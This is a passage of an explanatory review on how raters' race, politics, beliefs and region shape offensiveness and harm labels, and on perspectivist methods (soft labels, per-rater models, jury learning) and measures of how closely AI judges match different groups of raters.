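The researchers expected white raters to find the AAE posts more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference (*d* = 0.14, p > 0.1). With about 83 Black raters, the margin of error is roughly 0.23 either way, so the true difference could be as large as the one for anti-Black posts. The researchers point out that Black Americans vary in their views of AAE and that many non-Black people now use it on social media. Raters with stronger racist beliefs did rate the AAE posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09), and more conservative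 raters may have done so too (0.08, just short of significance).

The second experiment was closer to how people usually build a dataset. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post got six ratings: two from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black raters. The raters answered one question for each belief instead of a full scale. People with stronger racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive. Conservatives now rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the difference in racism ratings was especially large for posts containing a reclaimed slur. Black and white raters again didn't differ significantly in how they rated AAE posts.

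This is limited evidence of a reaction to dialect, because the AAE posts in the second experiment could also contain swear words or slurs, and conservatives in the first experiment objected to swearing even in posts without AAE. When the researchers separated AAE from swearing and slurs, conservatives didn't find the AAE posts significantly more offensive.

For anti-Black posts, though, racist beliefs were clearly the better predictor. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so racist beliefs account for about 26% of the differences in people's average ratings of these posts, politics for 14%, and race for only about 1%. These shares can't be added together, because racist beliefs and conservatism overlap, with a correlation of 0.70. The result for racist beliefs is also somewhat circular, because the belief scale and the rating partly measure the same opinion.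 A person who thinks that discrimination has ended is likely to see less wrong with a post that makes much the same point.

### Whose ratings Perspective API matched

The researchers also compared their raters with Perspective API, using the 571 posts. They split the raters into two groups on each characteristic and correlated the service's toxicity scores with each group's ratings. For anti-Black posts, the correlation with racism ratings was 0.29 for raters with stronger racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others. The difference had a p-value of 0.056, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. There was no significant difference for ratings of offensiveness, which are closer to what the service claims to measure.

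For AAE posts, the scores followed white raters' racism ratings more closely than Black raters', but the difference in correlation was only 0.08 (p = 0.07). There was clearer evidence that the scores were closer to the racism ratings of women (a difference of 0.22, p < 0.001), people who believed in one correct English (0.14, p = 0.003) and traditionalists (0.10, p = 0.030).

The researchers call this comparison a pilot. Of its 80 tests, 20 had p-values below 0.1. Chance alone would produce about eight if the service's scores matched all raters equally well, so the scores probably match some raters better than others. But the two results people are most likely to quote, about racist beliefs and race, are among the least certain.

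### Raters in different countries

The evidence described so far is all from the US. Davani and colleagues studied raters from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and had at least three people from each region rate every comment. They compared how well people agreed within a region and across regions, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In six of the eight regions, people agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders. The ratio of within-region to cross-region agreement was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36.

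That ratio compares two very small numbers, 0.14 within the region and 0.10 across regions. No region's internal agreement was above 0.14. Where people live makes a difference, but two people from the same region still agreed only slightly more often than by chance.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity, and Davani and colleagues sorted the participants into six groups with similar answers. One of these groups was more cohesive than any region, with a ratio of 1.46. In another, with a ratio of 0.75, members agreed with one another less than with outsiders. Overall, the regions were more distinctive than the moral-value groups, so beliefs don't always predict judgments better than demographics do. The most predictive beliefs in *Annotators with Attitudes* were about race and speech, the subjects of the posts, while this questionnaire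 covered moral values in general.

Comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation divided the regions most. One complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural regions didn't. This split doesn't match any obvious divide between liberal and traditional societies. It may not be stable, because with as few as three raters from a region, one person can decide its majority.

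D3CODE probably misses some differences between countries. All the comments were in English, and all the participants said they read and wrote it well. Comments from English-language sites also contain less about groups and conflicts that matter mainly elsewhere. Davani and colleagues didn't analyse caste, for example.

### Experience of toxicity, education and ratings of harm

In PluriHarms, participants imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer to each request, and rated how harmful the answer would be. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, as did people who used social media more. People with more education, men and liberals gave lower ratings. Experiencing toxicity may make people more alert to harm, or people who are already alert to harm may notice and remember more toxicity.

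These results differ from those for offensiveness. Race made a significant difference in POPQUORN and education didn't, while in PluriHarms it was the other way round, at least when Li and colleagues considered each characteristic separately. Liberals also gave lower harm ratings in PluriHarms, though in *Annotators with Attitudes* they found anti-Black posts more offensive than conservatives did. So a judge that matches liberal raters on racist posts may not match them on dangerous requests. All of these effects are uncertain, because the PluriHarms analysis also didn't adjust for the individual rater, and it compared education levels among just 100 people.

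Li and colleagues found that features of the request, such as a risk to children or a link to crime, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological characteristics explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of characteristics.

### How much a group reveals about one person

Part of the reason for those low figures is that most of the variation is between requests, and no characteristic of a rater can explain why one request is worse than another. A fairer test looks only at disagreement about the same text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, did this for D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN. They treated every rating as a yes or no, and divided it into three parts:

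rating = baseline for the text + shift for the rater's background + individual remainder

The shift can depend on the text, so a group may be stricter than average about one comment and more lenient about another. The remainder is the part of the person's answer that demographics don't explain, including personal taste, mood and mistakes.

No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Two people who shared a characteristic agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two who didn't, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. The 26% for racist beliefs isn't directly comparable, because it is based on each person's average over five posts, and averaging removes much of the unexplained variation in individual ratings.

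A real difference between groups can be of little use for predicting one person's judgment. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another group of the same size call a text offensive. With thousands of raters, the difference would be clear. But guessing a rater's answer from their group would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Two people from the same group would agree 50.5% of the time, and two from different groups 49.5%. Group membership would explain 1% of the variation in answers.

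A difference between groups can also matter to a filter even when it explains only a small share of the variation. In this example the share is the square of the gap between the groups, so 6.2% would correspond to a gap of about 25 points, such as 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other judging a text harmful. A filter would remove the text if it followed the first group's majority and keep it if it followed the second's. The shares Wang and colleagues report summarise whole datasets, so some texts will divide groups more than this and many will divide them less.

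The number of raters determines whether such a gap is detectable. Wang and colleagues explain that individual differences tend to cancel out in an average, and the variance they add shrinks in proportion to the number of people. With four raters from each group, the 10-point gap between 55% and 45% would have a standard error of about 35 points, too large for the gap to be detected. With 100 from each group, the standard error would be about 7 points. POPQUORN and most of Measuring Hate Speech can therefore show how groups differ across many texts, but not reliably how they differ on one. DICES is better suited to comparing groups on a single text, though its 104 raters include only 23 Black and 25 white people.

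Knowing some of a person's ratings helps predict their others. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a participant's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict their ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points on the 100-point scale. When they showed it the average ratings of all participants instead, the error was 25.4 points.

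## When raters disagree: the case against a single correct label

Most developers discard the differences between raters before they train or test a model, usually by keeping only the most common answer as the gold label (majority voting).

### How majority voting removes a minority view

Suppose nine people, seven from group A and two from group B, rate 100 posts as "offensive" or "not offensive". All nine agree on 80 posts. On the other 20, both B raters say "offensive" and all seven A raters say "not offensive", so the gold label, set by majority vote, is "not offensive". A model that matches every gold label gets a perfect score. It agrees with group A on all 100 posts and with group B on 80.

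A developer who has only the gold labels can't discover this gap. Agreement on 80 posts may also sound better than it is. If everyone agrees that 10 of those 80 posts are offensive, group B finds 30 posts offensive in total, and the model catches only 10 of them.

Recruiting more varied raters doesn't necessarily change the gold labels. With five A raters and four B raters, the vote on the 20 posts would be 5 to 4 and the labels would stay the same. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) also argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that diverse recruitment isn't enough if developers then combine the labels.

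Many datasets have only three or so ratings per post, so a post's label depends partly on who happens to rate it. If a developer picks three of the nine people at random for each post, both B raters will be among them one time in twelve. One or two of the 20 posts will then probably get the label "offensive", even if all 20 contain the same phrase. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes how majority labels can contradict each other even when each rater is perfectly consistent.

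In practice, gold labels favour larger groups. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites a 2021 finding that they match white raters' judgements more closely than those of Black raters, who are underrepresented among the people who usually do the labelling. Comparing groups on one characteristic at a time can also hide a minority. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant) examines safety labels from demographically varied raters and finds differences between intersectional groups, which are defined by a combination of characteristics. Existing ways of combining labels erased these differences.

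### The perspectivist argument

*Perspectivism* is the view that disagreement among raters can be information about the text and its readers, and that developers should keep it in the data, the model and the evaluation. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, made the general case, and a version of their paper appeared in 2023 with Cabitza as first author. Applied to offensive language, and with points that Fleisig and colleagues added in 2024, the argument runs roughly like this:

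1. Competent, attentive raters sometimes disagree about whether a text is offensive.
2. Some of this disagreement is systematic, so that certain people regularly differ from others in the same direction.
3. No fact beyond readers' judgments settles who is right.
4. Combining the judgments into one label hides the disagreement.
5. Therefore, developers shouldn't use single labels as the only target when they train and test models.

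The conclusion is modest. Developers may still use gold labels, and a filter may still give a single answer.

Basile and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. A weak perspectivist collects many judgments, then reduces them to one label, perhaps by a more careful method than a simple majority. A strong perspectivist keeps all the judgments throughout training and testing.

One weak method asks at least 12 people about each text and keeps the majority label only if the majority is statistically significant. With 12 people and the usual 5% level, that requires a vote of at least 10 to 2. The method still overrules the two dissenters in a 10-to-2 vote. It discards texts with closer votes, such as 9 to 3, which avoids overruling the dissenters but means the model never learns from the texts that divide people most.

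Many researchers who train on raters' separate labels still test against a single gold label per item. According to Fleisig and colleagues, a 2022 review found this in most perspectivist papers. On such a test, a model that always matches group A's labels still gets a perfect score.

### Carelessness and unclear questions

Some raters are incompetent and inattentive, and their mistakes look like disagreement, so developers have often removed raters who differ too much from the rest. Fleisig and colleagues object that this confuses statistical bias with prejudice. A rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased, but if that rater belongs to the community a post is about and understands it better than the others, the average may be the prejudiced judgment.

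Perspectivists therefore prefer checks that don't depend on agreement with other raters. A developer can show a rater the same post twice, include a few posts with answers no attentive person would dispute, or set qualification tasks before the main work.

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) gives unreliable raters less weight instead of removing them. If a rater is 60% reliable and says "offensive", the method counts 0.6 towards "offensive" and 0.4 towards "don't know". This distinguishes a text on which reliable raters disagree from one that only unreliable raters have judged. But the result depends heavily on how the developer measures reliability. One simple measure is a rater's average agreement with the others. In the example with nine raters, that would be 95% for each A rater and 82.5% for each B rater, so the method would discount the minority again.

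Attentive people can also disagree because they understand the question differently. In a 2023 experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. They seem to have considered the consequences of their answer. Raters may likewise answer "is this offensive?" differently depending on whether they think a "yes" will get the post removed.

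Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, look for such problems by breaking a label into several yes-or-no criteria. They check which criteria divide raters and which tend to apply to the same texts. In their test on sentences from commercial documents, most of the instability came from a few criteria. For offensive language, asking separately whether a text contains swearing and whether it insults a group might show that raters agree on both and differ only over whether swearing is offensive. The method can locate a disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the criterion is vague or people hold different views.

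### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

A label can be correct or incorrect when raters have a clear rule to apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls annotation *prescriptive* when raters apply a written rule regardless of their own opinions, and *descriptive* when they give those opinions. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to enforce its content policy, while a researcher studying what readers find hateful needs descriptive ones.

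To show the difference, researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question and instructions | Average agreement between raters | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
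| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ adjusts for chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the first group, most answers were the same, so raters would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. That is why 73.9% agreement gives such a low κ.

The experiment also helps answer the objection that raters disagree because they are careless. People were assigned to the groups at random, so each group probably had a similar number of careless raters. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement in the first group, the group with detailed guidelines couldn't have agreed so well.

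The short definition didn't increase agreement. People who received it seem to have relied on their own views, even though the question implied a correct answer. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets are similar, with labels that neither record a range of opinions properly nor follow one rule consistently.

If a company's policy prohibits all slurs, whoever uses them, a rater who accepts a reclaimed slur has made a mistake, even if no reader minds it. The perspectivist can accept this, because the policy settles what the company prohibits but not what readers find offensive. People can also read and challenge a written policy, which is much harder to do with the combined opinions of anonymous raters.

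No policy covers every case, so raters have to use their own judgment on the rest. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each text. If two raters disagree, a developer can then see whether they applied different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently.

### Whether a rater can be wrong

Disagreement alone can't show that a question has no correct answer. The facts about a tumour don't depend on who is looking at it, yet Basile and colleagues cite research in which agreement (κ) among specialists assessing ovarian cancer slides was only 0.25, about as low as among people giving personal opinions about hateful tweets.

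The third premise is therefore strongest for the question "is this offensive to you?" and weaker for questions about harm, which depends on consequences. A majority of doctors can judge whether a diabetic can safely stop taking insulin better than a varied group of people without medical training can. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that, for each task, developers choose a point between a "democratic" approach, which counts everyone equally, and an "expert-driven" one.

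They also count lived experience as a kind of expertise, which fits poorly with the third premise. In 2023, Fleisig and colleagues gave two reasons for listening to the group that a text targets: its members are the most affected, and they probably know the most about the harm. The second reason assumes there is something to know about the harm beyond readers' judgments. Otherwise the majority could be unrepresentative but not wrong, and the paper's title suggests it can be wrong.

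The argument still works if perspectivists replace this premise with a weaker one, that counting votes doesn't settle who is right. This holds if there is no correct answer, or if there is one that the minority is better placed to see. In both cases, a developer has a reason to keep the minority's labels.

### Views that deserve no weight

Now suppose that the 20 disputed posts are racist, that the seven A raters call them offensive, and that the two B raters see nothing wrong with them. Few people would mind if the gold labels left out the B raters' view. But majority voting works the same way as in the first example. It can't distinguish a minority that has noticed something the majority missed from a minority that excuses racism. If most of the raters excused racism, the gold labels would mark these posts as inoffensive.

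Perspectivists reply that recording a view doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. A developer who keeps each rater's labels separate can leave some raters out of a decision and explain why. Fleisig and colleagues note that developers rarely state the limits of acceptable disagreement. In their example, a rater could reasonably label a painting of a bird as "painting" or "bird", but not as "cat". The limits are much harder to set for offensive language, and perspectivism doesn't determine where they should be, but it does make it harder for a developer to avoid the question by relying on a vote.

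### The risk of stereotyping

Sorting raters by race or gender can suggest that everyone in a group thinks alike. Demographics explain only a small part of the disagreement about any one text, so a model that relied on them alone would often misrepresent the people it was supposed to include.

Perspectivists can reply that systematic disagreement doesn't have to be demographic. Two research teams tested this on a dataset in which five people rated each of 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, from 0 to 4. Fleisig and colleagues, and Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) in *Jury Learning*, each trained models to predict each person's ratings. The table shows the average error in points. The teams used different test sets, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

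| What the model had besides the comment | Fleisig and colleagues (2023) | Gordon and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Answers to a survey about online content | 0.79 | – |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | – |
| Demographics and a code identifying the rater | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Gordon and colleagues' model improved more from a code identifying each rater than from the rater's demographics. The code let the model learn how each person differed from others in the same groups. Identifying codes didn't help Fleisig and colleagues' model, possibly because they added the codes to a language model's input text, and such models make poor use of arbitrary codes.

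The survey asked, for example, whether people had seen toxic content and whether they considered it a problem. Their answers reduced the error as much as demographics did, and the questions are less intrusive than ones about sexual orientation or religion. The 0.69 for both together needs some caution because fewer than 9% of the combinations of answers belonged to more than one rater. A full profile therefore almost identifies a person, and the model may partly have learned about individuals.

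### A filter must still decide

A filter has to block a text or let it through, however many views the dataset contains. Fleisig and colleagues reply that societies also make binding decisions without unanimous agreement. Separate labels let a developer choose a rule and state it. In the first example, a filter that follows the majority of all raters keeps all 20 posts, while one that blocks whatever most of either group finds offensive removes them all.

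A language model can also rewrite its own text. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a system with many possible outputs can sometimes find one that satisfies people who want different things. But when readers object to the dialect itself, rewriting "I saw his ass yesterday" as "I saw him yesterday" would satisfy them and also remove the African American English.

### Predicting the distribution of labels

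Several methods apply strong perspectivism by training a model to predict how readers would judge a text. A developer could use such a model to check a language model's output, so the verdict would come from predictions about readers instead of the language model's own judgment. Most of the tests used social media posts written by people, so it is less certain how well the predictions would work on machine-written text.

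The simplest method replaces the gold label with the share of raters who chose each answer, often called a soft label. For a post with a 7-to-2 vote, the target is 0.22 for "offensive" and 0.78 for "not offensive". Training then minimises

loss = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

where p(c) is the share of raters who chose answer c and q(c) is the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.22, the loss is 0.53. If it gives only 0.01, the loss is 1.03. The model therefore does best by reproducing the raters' split, whereas a gold label would push it towards zero.

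In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) compared this method with majority voting on four datasets, using two language models. The soft-label models came closer to the raters' distributions every time. On a dataset of hate speech from the social network Gab, they also predicted the majority label much better. One model's F1 score, averaged over hateful and other posts, rose from 48.6 to 72.3.

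This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the majority-vote models had apparently learned to do little more than call every post "not hateful". About 91% of the Gab posts were not hateful by majority vote, so a model that gave every post that label would score about 48. On a dataset of abuse in conversations with chatbots, soft labels improved one model's F1 score but reduced the other's from 61.2 to 49.0.

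A distribution also leaves out who disagreed and why. The 0.22 would be the same whether the two dissenters came from group B or were unusually strict members of group A. It hides the distinction Khurana and colleagues draw between missing context and differing opinions. Raters might split evenly over both a text in which "bitch" could refer to a woman or a dog and the text "I hate boomers", but more context would settle only the first disagreement.

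### One prediction per rater

In 2021, Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each rater's answers separately. Their main model has a shared part that processes the text and a small output layer for each rater. Each output layer learns only from the texts its rater labelled. For a new text, the model predicts how each rater would label it.

In the example with nine raters, the model might predict two "offensive" and seven "not offensive". A developer can take the majority vote of these predictions, look at the B raters alone, or treat disagreement as a warning. The variance is 0 if all nine agree and about 0.17 for a 7-to-2 split, so a filter could send texts above 0.15 to a human moderator. Across seven tasks on hate speech and emotions, the method predicted majority labels at least as well as models trained on those labels, and its uncertainty estimates tracked the raters' actual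 disagreement more closely than standard measures did.

The Gab dataset suits this method because it has just 18 raters, who labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. Other datasets have thousands of raters with a few labels each. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, reduced the work by grouping raters who tended to agree and making one prediction per group. For posts in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, they sorted 11 raters into three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, grouping generally worked better than predicting each rater or training on majority labels. But Belay and colleagues measured success against majority labels, so their results can't show whether the method represents minorities better.

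### Predicting the targeted group's judgment

The method in *When the Majority is Wrong* gives priority to the people a text is about. One model reads the text and names the group or groups it might harm. Another predicts how each rater from those groups would score it. Suppose a post mocks group B, and the predicted scores are 1 out of 4 for each of the seven A raters and 3 and 4 for the two B raters. The average over all nine is 1.6, but the method reports 3.5, the average for the B raters.

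Fleisig and colleagues found that this reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating by 22%, compared with a model that had no information about raters. It also removes one source of bias, because a developer doesn't have to decide who is relevant to each text. But the method depends on the first model identifying the right group, and it helps little when a text targets nobody. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means only that someone saw a man. Speakers of the dialect are the readers whose judgment matters most here, and a search for targets wouldn't find them.

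### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues let a developer choose whose judgments count by setting the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight other people. The program draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts the score each would give the new text, and averages the 12 scores. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median, so one odd juror has little influence. It also reports how often the juries disagreed about the verdict.

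The makeup of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose the program predicts a score of 0 for every A rater and 3 for every B rater, and calls a comment toxic if the average is 1 or more. On a jury of 12, replacing one A rater with a fourth B rater raises the average from 0.75 to 1, which makes the comment toxic. The original dataset also acts as an implicit jury, in which raters who supplied more of the labels have more influence. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of that implicit jury was white.

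"Jury Learning" asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the implicit jury behind a standard model, and they changed an average of 13.6% of that model's verdicts. Changes were more common for comments on which the original raters disagreed.

Jury learning makes the choice of judges visible but doesn't ensure that it is a good one. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist model, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries. The jurors' verdicts are also only predictions. The people being simulated never read the text, and they can't discuss a case and change their minds as real jurors can.

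### Whom these models predict badly

In Gordon and colleagues' test, a standard model trained on combined labels had an average error of 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Their method, which predicts each rater's labels individually, reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. It therefore helped the group for which the standard model had been least accurate, although group averages can hide people who disagree with most of their group.

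Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 methods of predicting individual raters' answers in 46 English-language datasets. The methods included a version of Davani and colleagues' method with one output per rater, and none used demographic information. The more a person disagreed with other raters, the worse the methods predicted that person's answers. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025, where the largest possible error is 1. If the answers and predictions are all yes or no, that is 2.5 more mistakes per 100 answers. The result didn't depend on any single family of methods.

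Methods designed to preserve minority views do worst for the people with the most unusual ones. This may be partly because the methods learn about each rater partly from the others, which pulls predictions towards common opinions. But raters who click at random also often disagree with the others, and no method could predict their answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to remove such raters, so it is unclear how much of the extra error comes from unpopular opinions and how much from carelessness.

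Lowmanstone and colleagues had also expected worse predictions for people who gave fewer ratings, but found no significant effect. This doesn't show that a dataset needs only a few members of a minority, because they compared individuals, all of whom had at least one rating in the training data, and didn't test what happens when a whole group is small or missing. They also tried having language models predict the ratings directly, but in early experiments this was too expensive and no more accurate than the other methods.

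## Measuring how closely a model's judgments match each group of raters

Separate labels also let researchers ask whose ratings an ordinary judge resembles, even if nobody trained it to imitate a particular group. They usually start with a *default judge*, a judge given no instruction about whose point of view to take. The comparison has five steps:

1. Give the judge the same texts that people rated, and ask it the same question with the same possible answers.
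2. Sort the human ratings of each text by the raters' groups.
3. Choose a measure of closeness and calculate it for each group.
4. Test whether the difference between groups is larger than chance would produce.
5. Check whether something other than the groups' views, such as the number of raters, could explain the difference.

A model's ratings can be hard to compare with human ratings if the two were collected differently. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 give each chatbot conversation in DICES-350 a single score from 1 to 5, partly because this produced fewer badly formatted answers. GPT-4 could give a minor breach a 2, whereas a human rater's answers counted a conversation as unsafe if even one of them was "yes".

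Occhipinti and colleagues kept the question and answers the same and read the judge's probabilities for the five possible answers. As with self-diagnosis, rescaling these probabilities could hide that a model was unlikely to give any of the five answers, but together they received at least 96.7% of the probability in every base model and at least 99.7% in every instruction-tuned one.

### Three measures of closeness

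*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) averaged each group's ratings of each text and calculated the correlation (Pearson's *r*) between those averages and the model's verdicts. Correlation doesn't measure how strict the model is overall. If a group's averages for four texts are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model's scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1. But a filter that removes every text scoring 4 or more would remove two texts based on the model's scores and only one based on the group's averages.

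Exact agreement is the share of individual ratings that the judge matches. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, used it on 219,359 ratings from five datasets, and about 60% matched. Exact agreement falls when a judge is too strict, but it counts a near miss as no better than the opposite answer. It also depends on how common each answer is. If 90% of one group's ratings and 80% of another's are "not offensive", a judge that gives this answer every time, regardless of the text, will match the first group better.

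The third measure compares the judge's whole distribution of probabilities with the group's distribution of ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues calculate a similarity score, *s*:

s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

EMD = Σ |P_k − Q_k|, for k from 1 to K − 1

K is the number of points on the scale. P_k is the total probability the judge gives to the lowest k points, and Q_k is the share of the group's ratings on those points. EMD stands for earth mover's distance. If the two distributions were piles of earth, EMD would be the work needed to reshape one into the other, calculated as the amount moved multiplied by the number of steps it travels. On a five-point scale EMD is at most 4, so *s* runs from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for a perfect match.

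### A worked example

The Reddit comment about men who tell women what to do with their bodies shows how this works. The scale has five points, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The number of men who chose each point was 0, 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the number of women was 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The default judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, gave the five points probabilities of 0, 0.07, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.01. Adding these up from the left gives the cumulative shares.

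| | Point 1 | Points 1–2 | Points 1–3 | Points 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Default judge | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

For the men, the differences from the judge are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which add up to 0.97. Then *s* is 1 − 0.97/4, or about 0.76. For the women, the differences are 0.50, 0.43, 0.28 and 0.24, which add up to 1.45, so *s* is about 0.64.

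Comparing averages would have missed this, because both groups average 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the judge averages about 0.62. The judge's distance from the men comes entirely from being stricter. It is stricter than the women by the same amount, and it also fails to reproduce the disagreement among the women.

With so few raters, though, a single changed answer could reverse the result. If one of the women who chose the lowest point had chosen the fourth instead, *s* for the women would have been about 0.83, higher than for the men. The original gap could also easily be due to chance. Of the 35 ways to divide these eight people into two groups of four, 23 give a gap at least as large.

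The example also shows that a judge can score well on *s* while ignoring the text. A judge that always gave every point on the scale a probability of 0.2 would score about 0.78 for the men and 0.85 for the women, higher than the real judge on both. Even probabilities score well when the human ratings are spread out too. This matters in practice because base models give fairly even probabilities, while instruction-tuned models usually concentrate on one or two answers. On a measure where 1 means perfectly even, Occhipinti and colleagues found averages of 0.92 for base models and 0.27 for instruction-tuned ones.

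They therefore repeated their comparisons with *mode accuracy*, which measures only whether the judge's most likely answer is also the group's most common one. An even spread does not raise the score, but the measure is crude. In the example, the judge's most likely answer is the fourth point, which nobody chose, so the judge scores zero for both groups.

### Unequal numbers of raters

Most datasets have many more White raters than Black raters. An average of fewer ratings is noisier, so a judge can correlate better with White raters' average ratings even if it matches both groups' underlying views equally well.

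The size of the effect depends on *reliability*, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between texts as the group sees them. If a single rater has reliability q, the average of k raters has reliability

kq / (1 + (k − 1)q)

If the judge's own scores contain no random error, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of this number. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) cites values between 0.2 and 0.4 for agreement among people judging the toxicity of online discussions, so 0.3 is a reasonable assumption for q. The table also assumes a true correlation of 0.8 with every group.

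| Raters per text | Reliability of their average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The judge resembles White and Black raters equally by construction, but with seven White raters and one Black rater per text, its correlation would be 0.69 with White raters and 0.44 with Black raters. A reader could easily mistake this difference for a large racial bias.

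These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio of seven to one is close to the mix of raters in POPQUORN, the dataset of Reddit comments. On that dataset, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's verdicts correlated at 0.67 with White raters' averages and at 0.42 with Black raters'. This doesn't prove that the number of raters caused the gap, because the true values of q and the underlying correlations are unknown.

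Another of their results supports this. When they replaced averages with majority votes, the estimated gap shrank, and its 95% confidence interval moved from 0.19–0.29 to 0.03–0.19. The change makes little difference to the Black raters' labels, because a single rater's average and majority vote are the same. With seven White raters, a majority vote discards information that the average keeps, which probably lowers the judge's correlation with them.

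The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of raters from each group. Occhipinti and colleagues picked one rating at random from each group for each text, recalculated the gaps, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. Most of the base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but all of these models stayed closer to White raters.

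Using one rater per group makes the comparison fairer but lowers every score. If a large group's ratings of the Reddit comment had the same distribution as the judge's probabilities, the judge would score 1 against the whole group but only about 0.84 on average against one randomly chosen member. Scores from matched samples are therefore useful for comparing groups, but not for measuring how good the judge is.

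A group whose members agree with each other less will also show a lower observed correlation, even when the groups have equal numbers of raters and the same true correlation with the model. With seven raters each and a true correlation of 0.8, a q of 0.4 would give an observed correlation of 0.73, and a q of 0.2 would give 0.64. Researchers can correct for this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of each side's reliability. Wong and colleagues warn that correlations between averages may be strongly biased without such a correction.

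They also propose a version that works for categories and for texts with missing ratings. It compares pairs of ratings, one from each side, calculates how far their agreement exceeds chance, and divides the result by the square root of each side's internal agreement. They tested it on four million judgments of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, and its results correlated at 0.99 with Spearman's.

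Either correction requires an estimate of how much a group's members agree with each other. Texts that only one member rated can't provide that estimate, so correction is hardest to apply to the groups where it matters most.

### Difficult texts, sensitive raters and strict judges

Small groups may also have rated different texts from larger groups. NLPositionality used about 300 texts for its hate speech task and collected 1,831 ratings from White volunteers, 287 from Black volunteers and 65 from Native American volunteers, so the Native American ratings cover at most 65 of the texts. If those texts are easy to judge, such as obvious insults, the judge will seem to match Native American raters unusually well.

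Alipour and colleagues tried to separate such effects from demographics. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of an exact match between a judge and a rater, with the other factors held fixed. They considered:

- the difficulty of the text, based on how evenly its ratings were spread across the possible answers;
- the rater's sensitivity, based on how their rating ranked among all the ratings of that text;
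- agreement within the group, based on how close the rating was to the average for the rater's gender or ethnicity;
- the rating itself, because a judge that often answers "offensive" will match more of the people who do.

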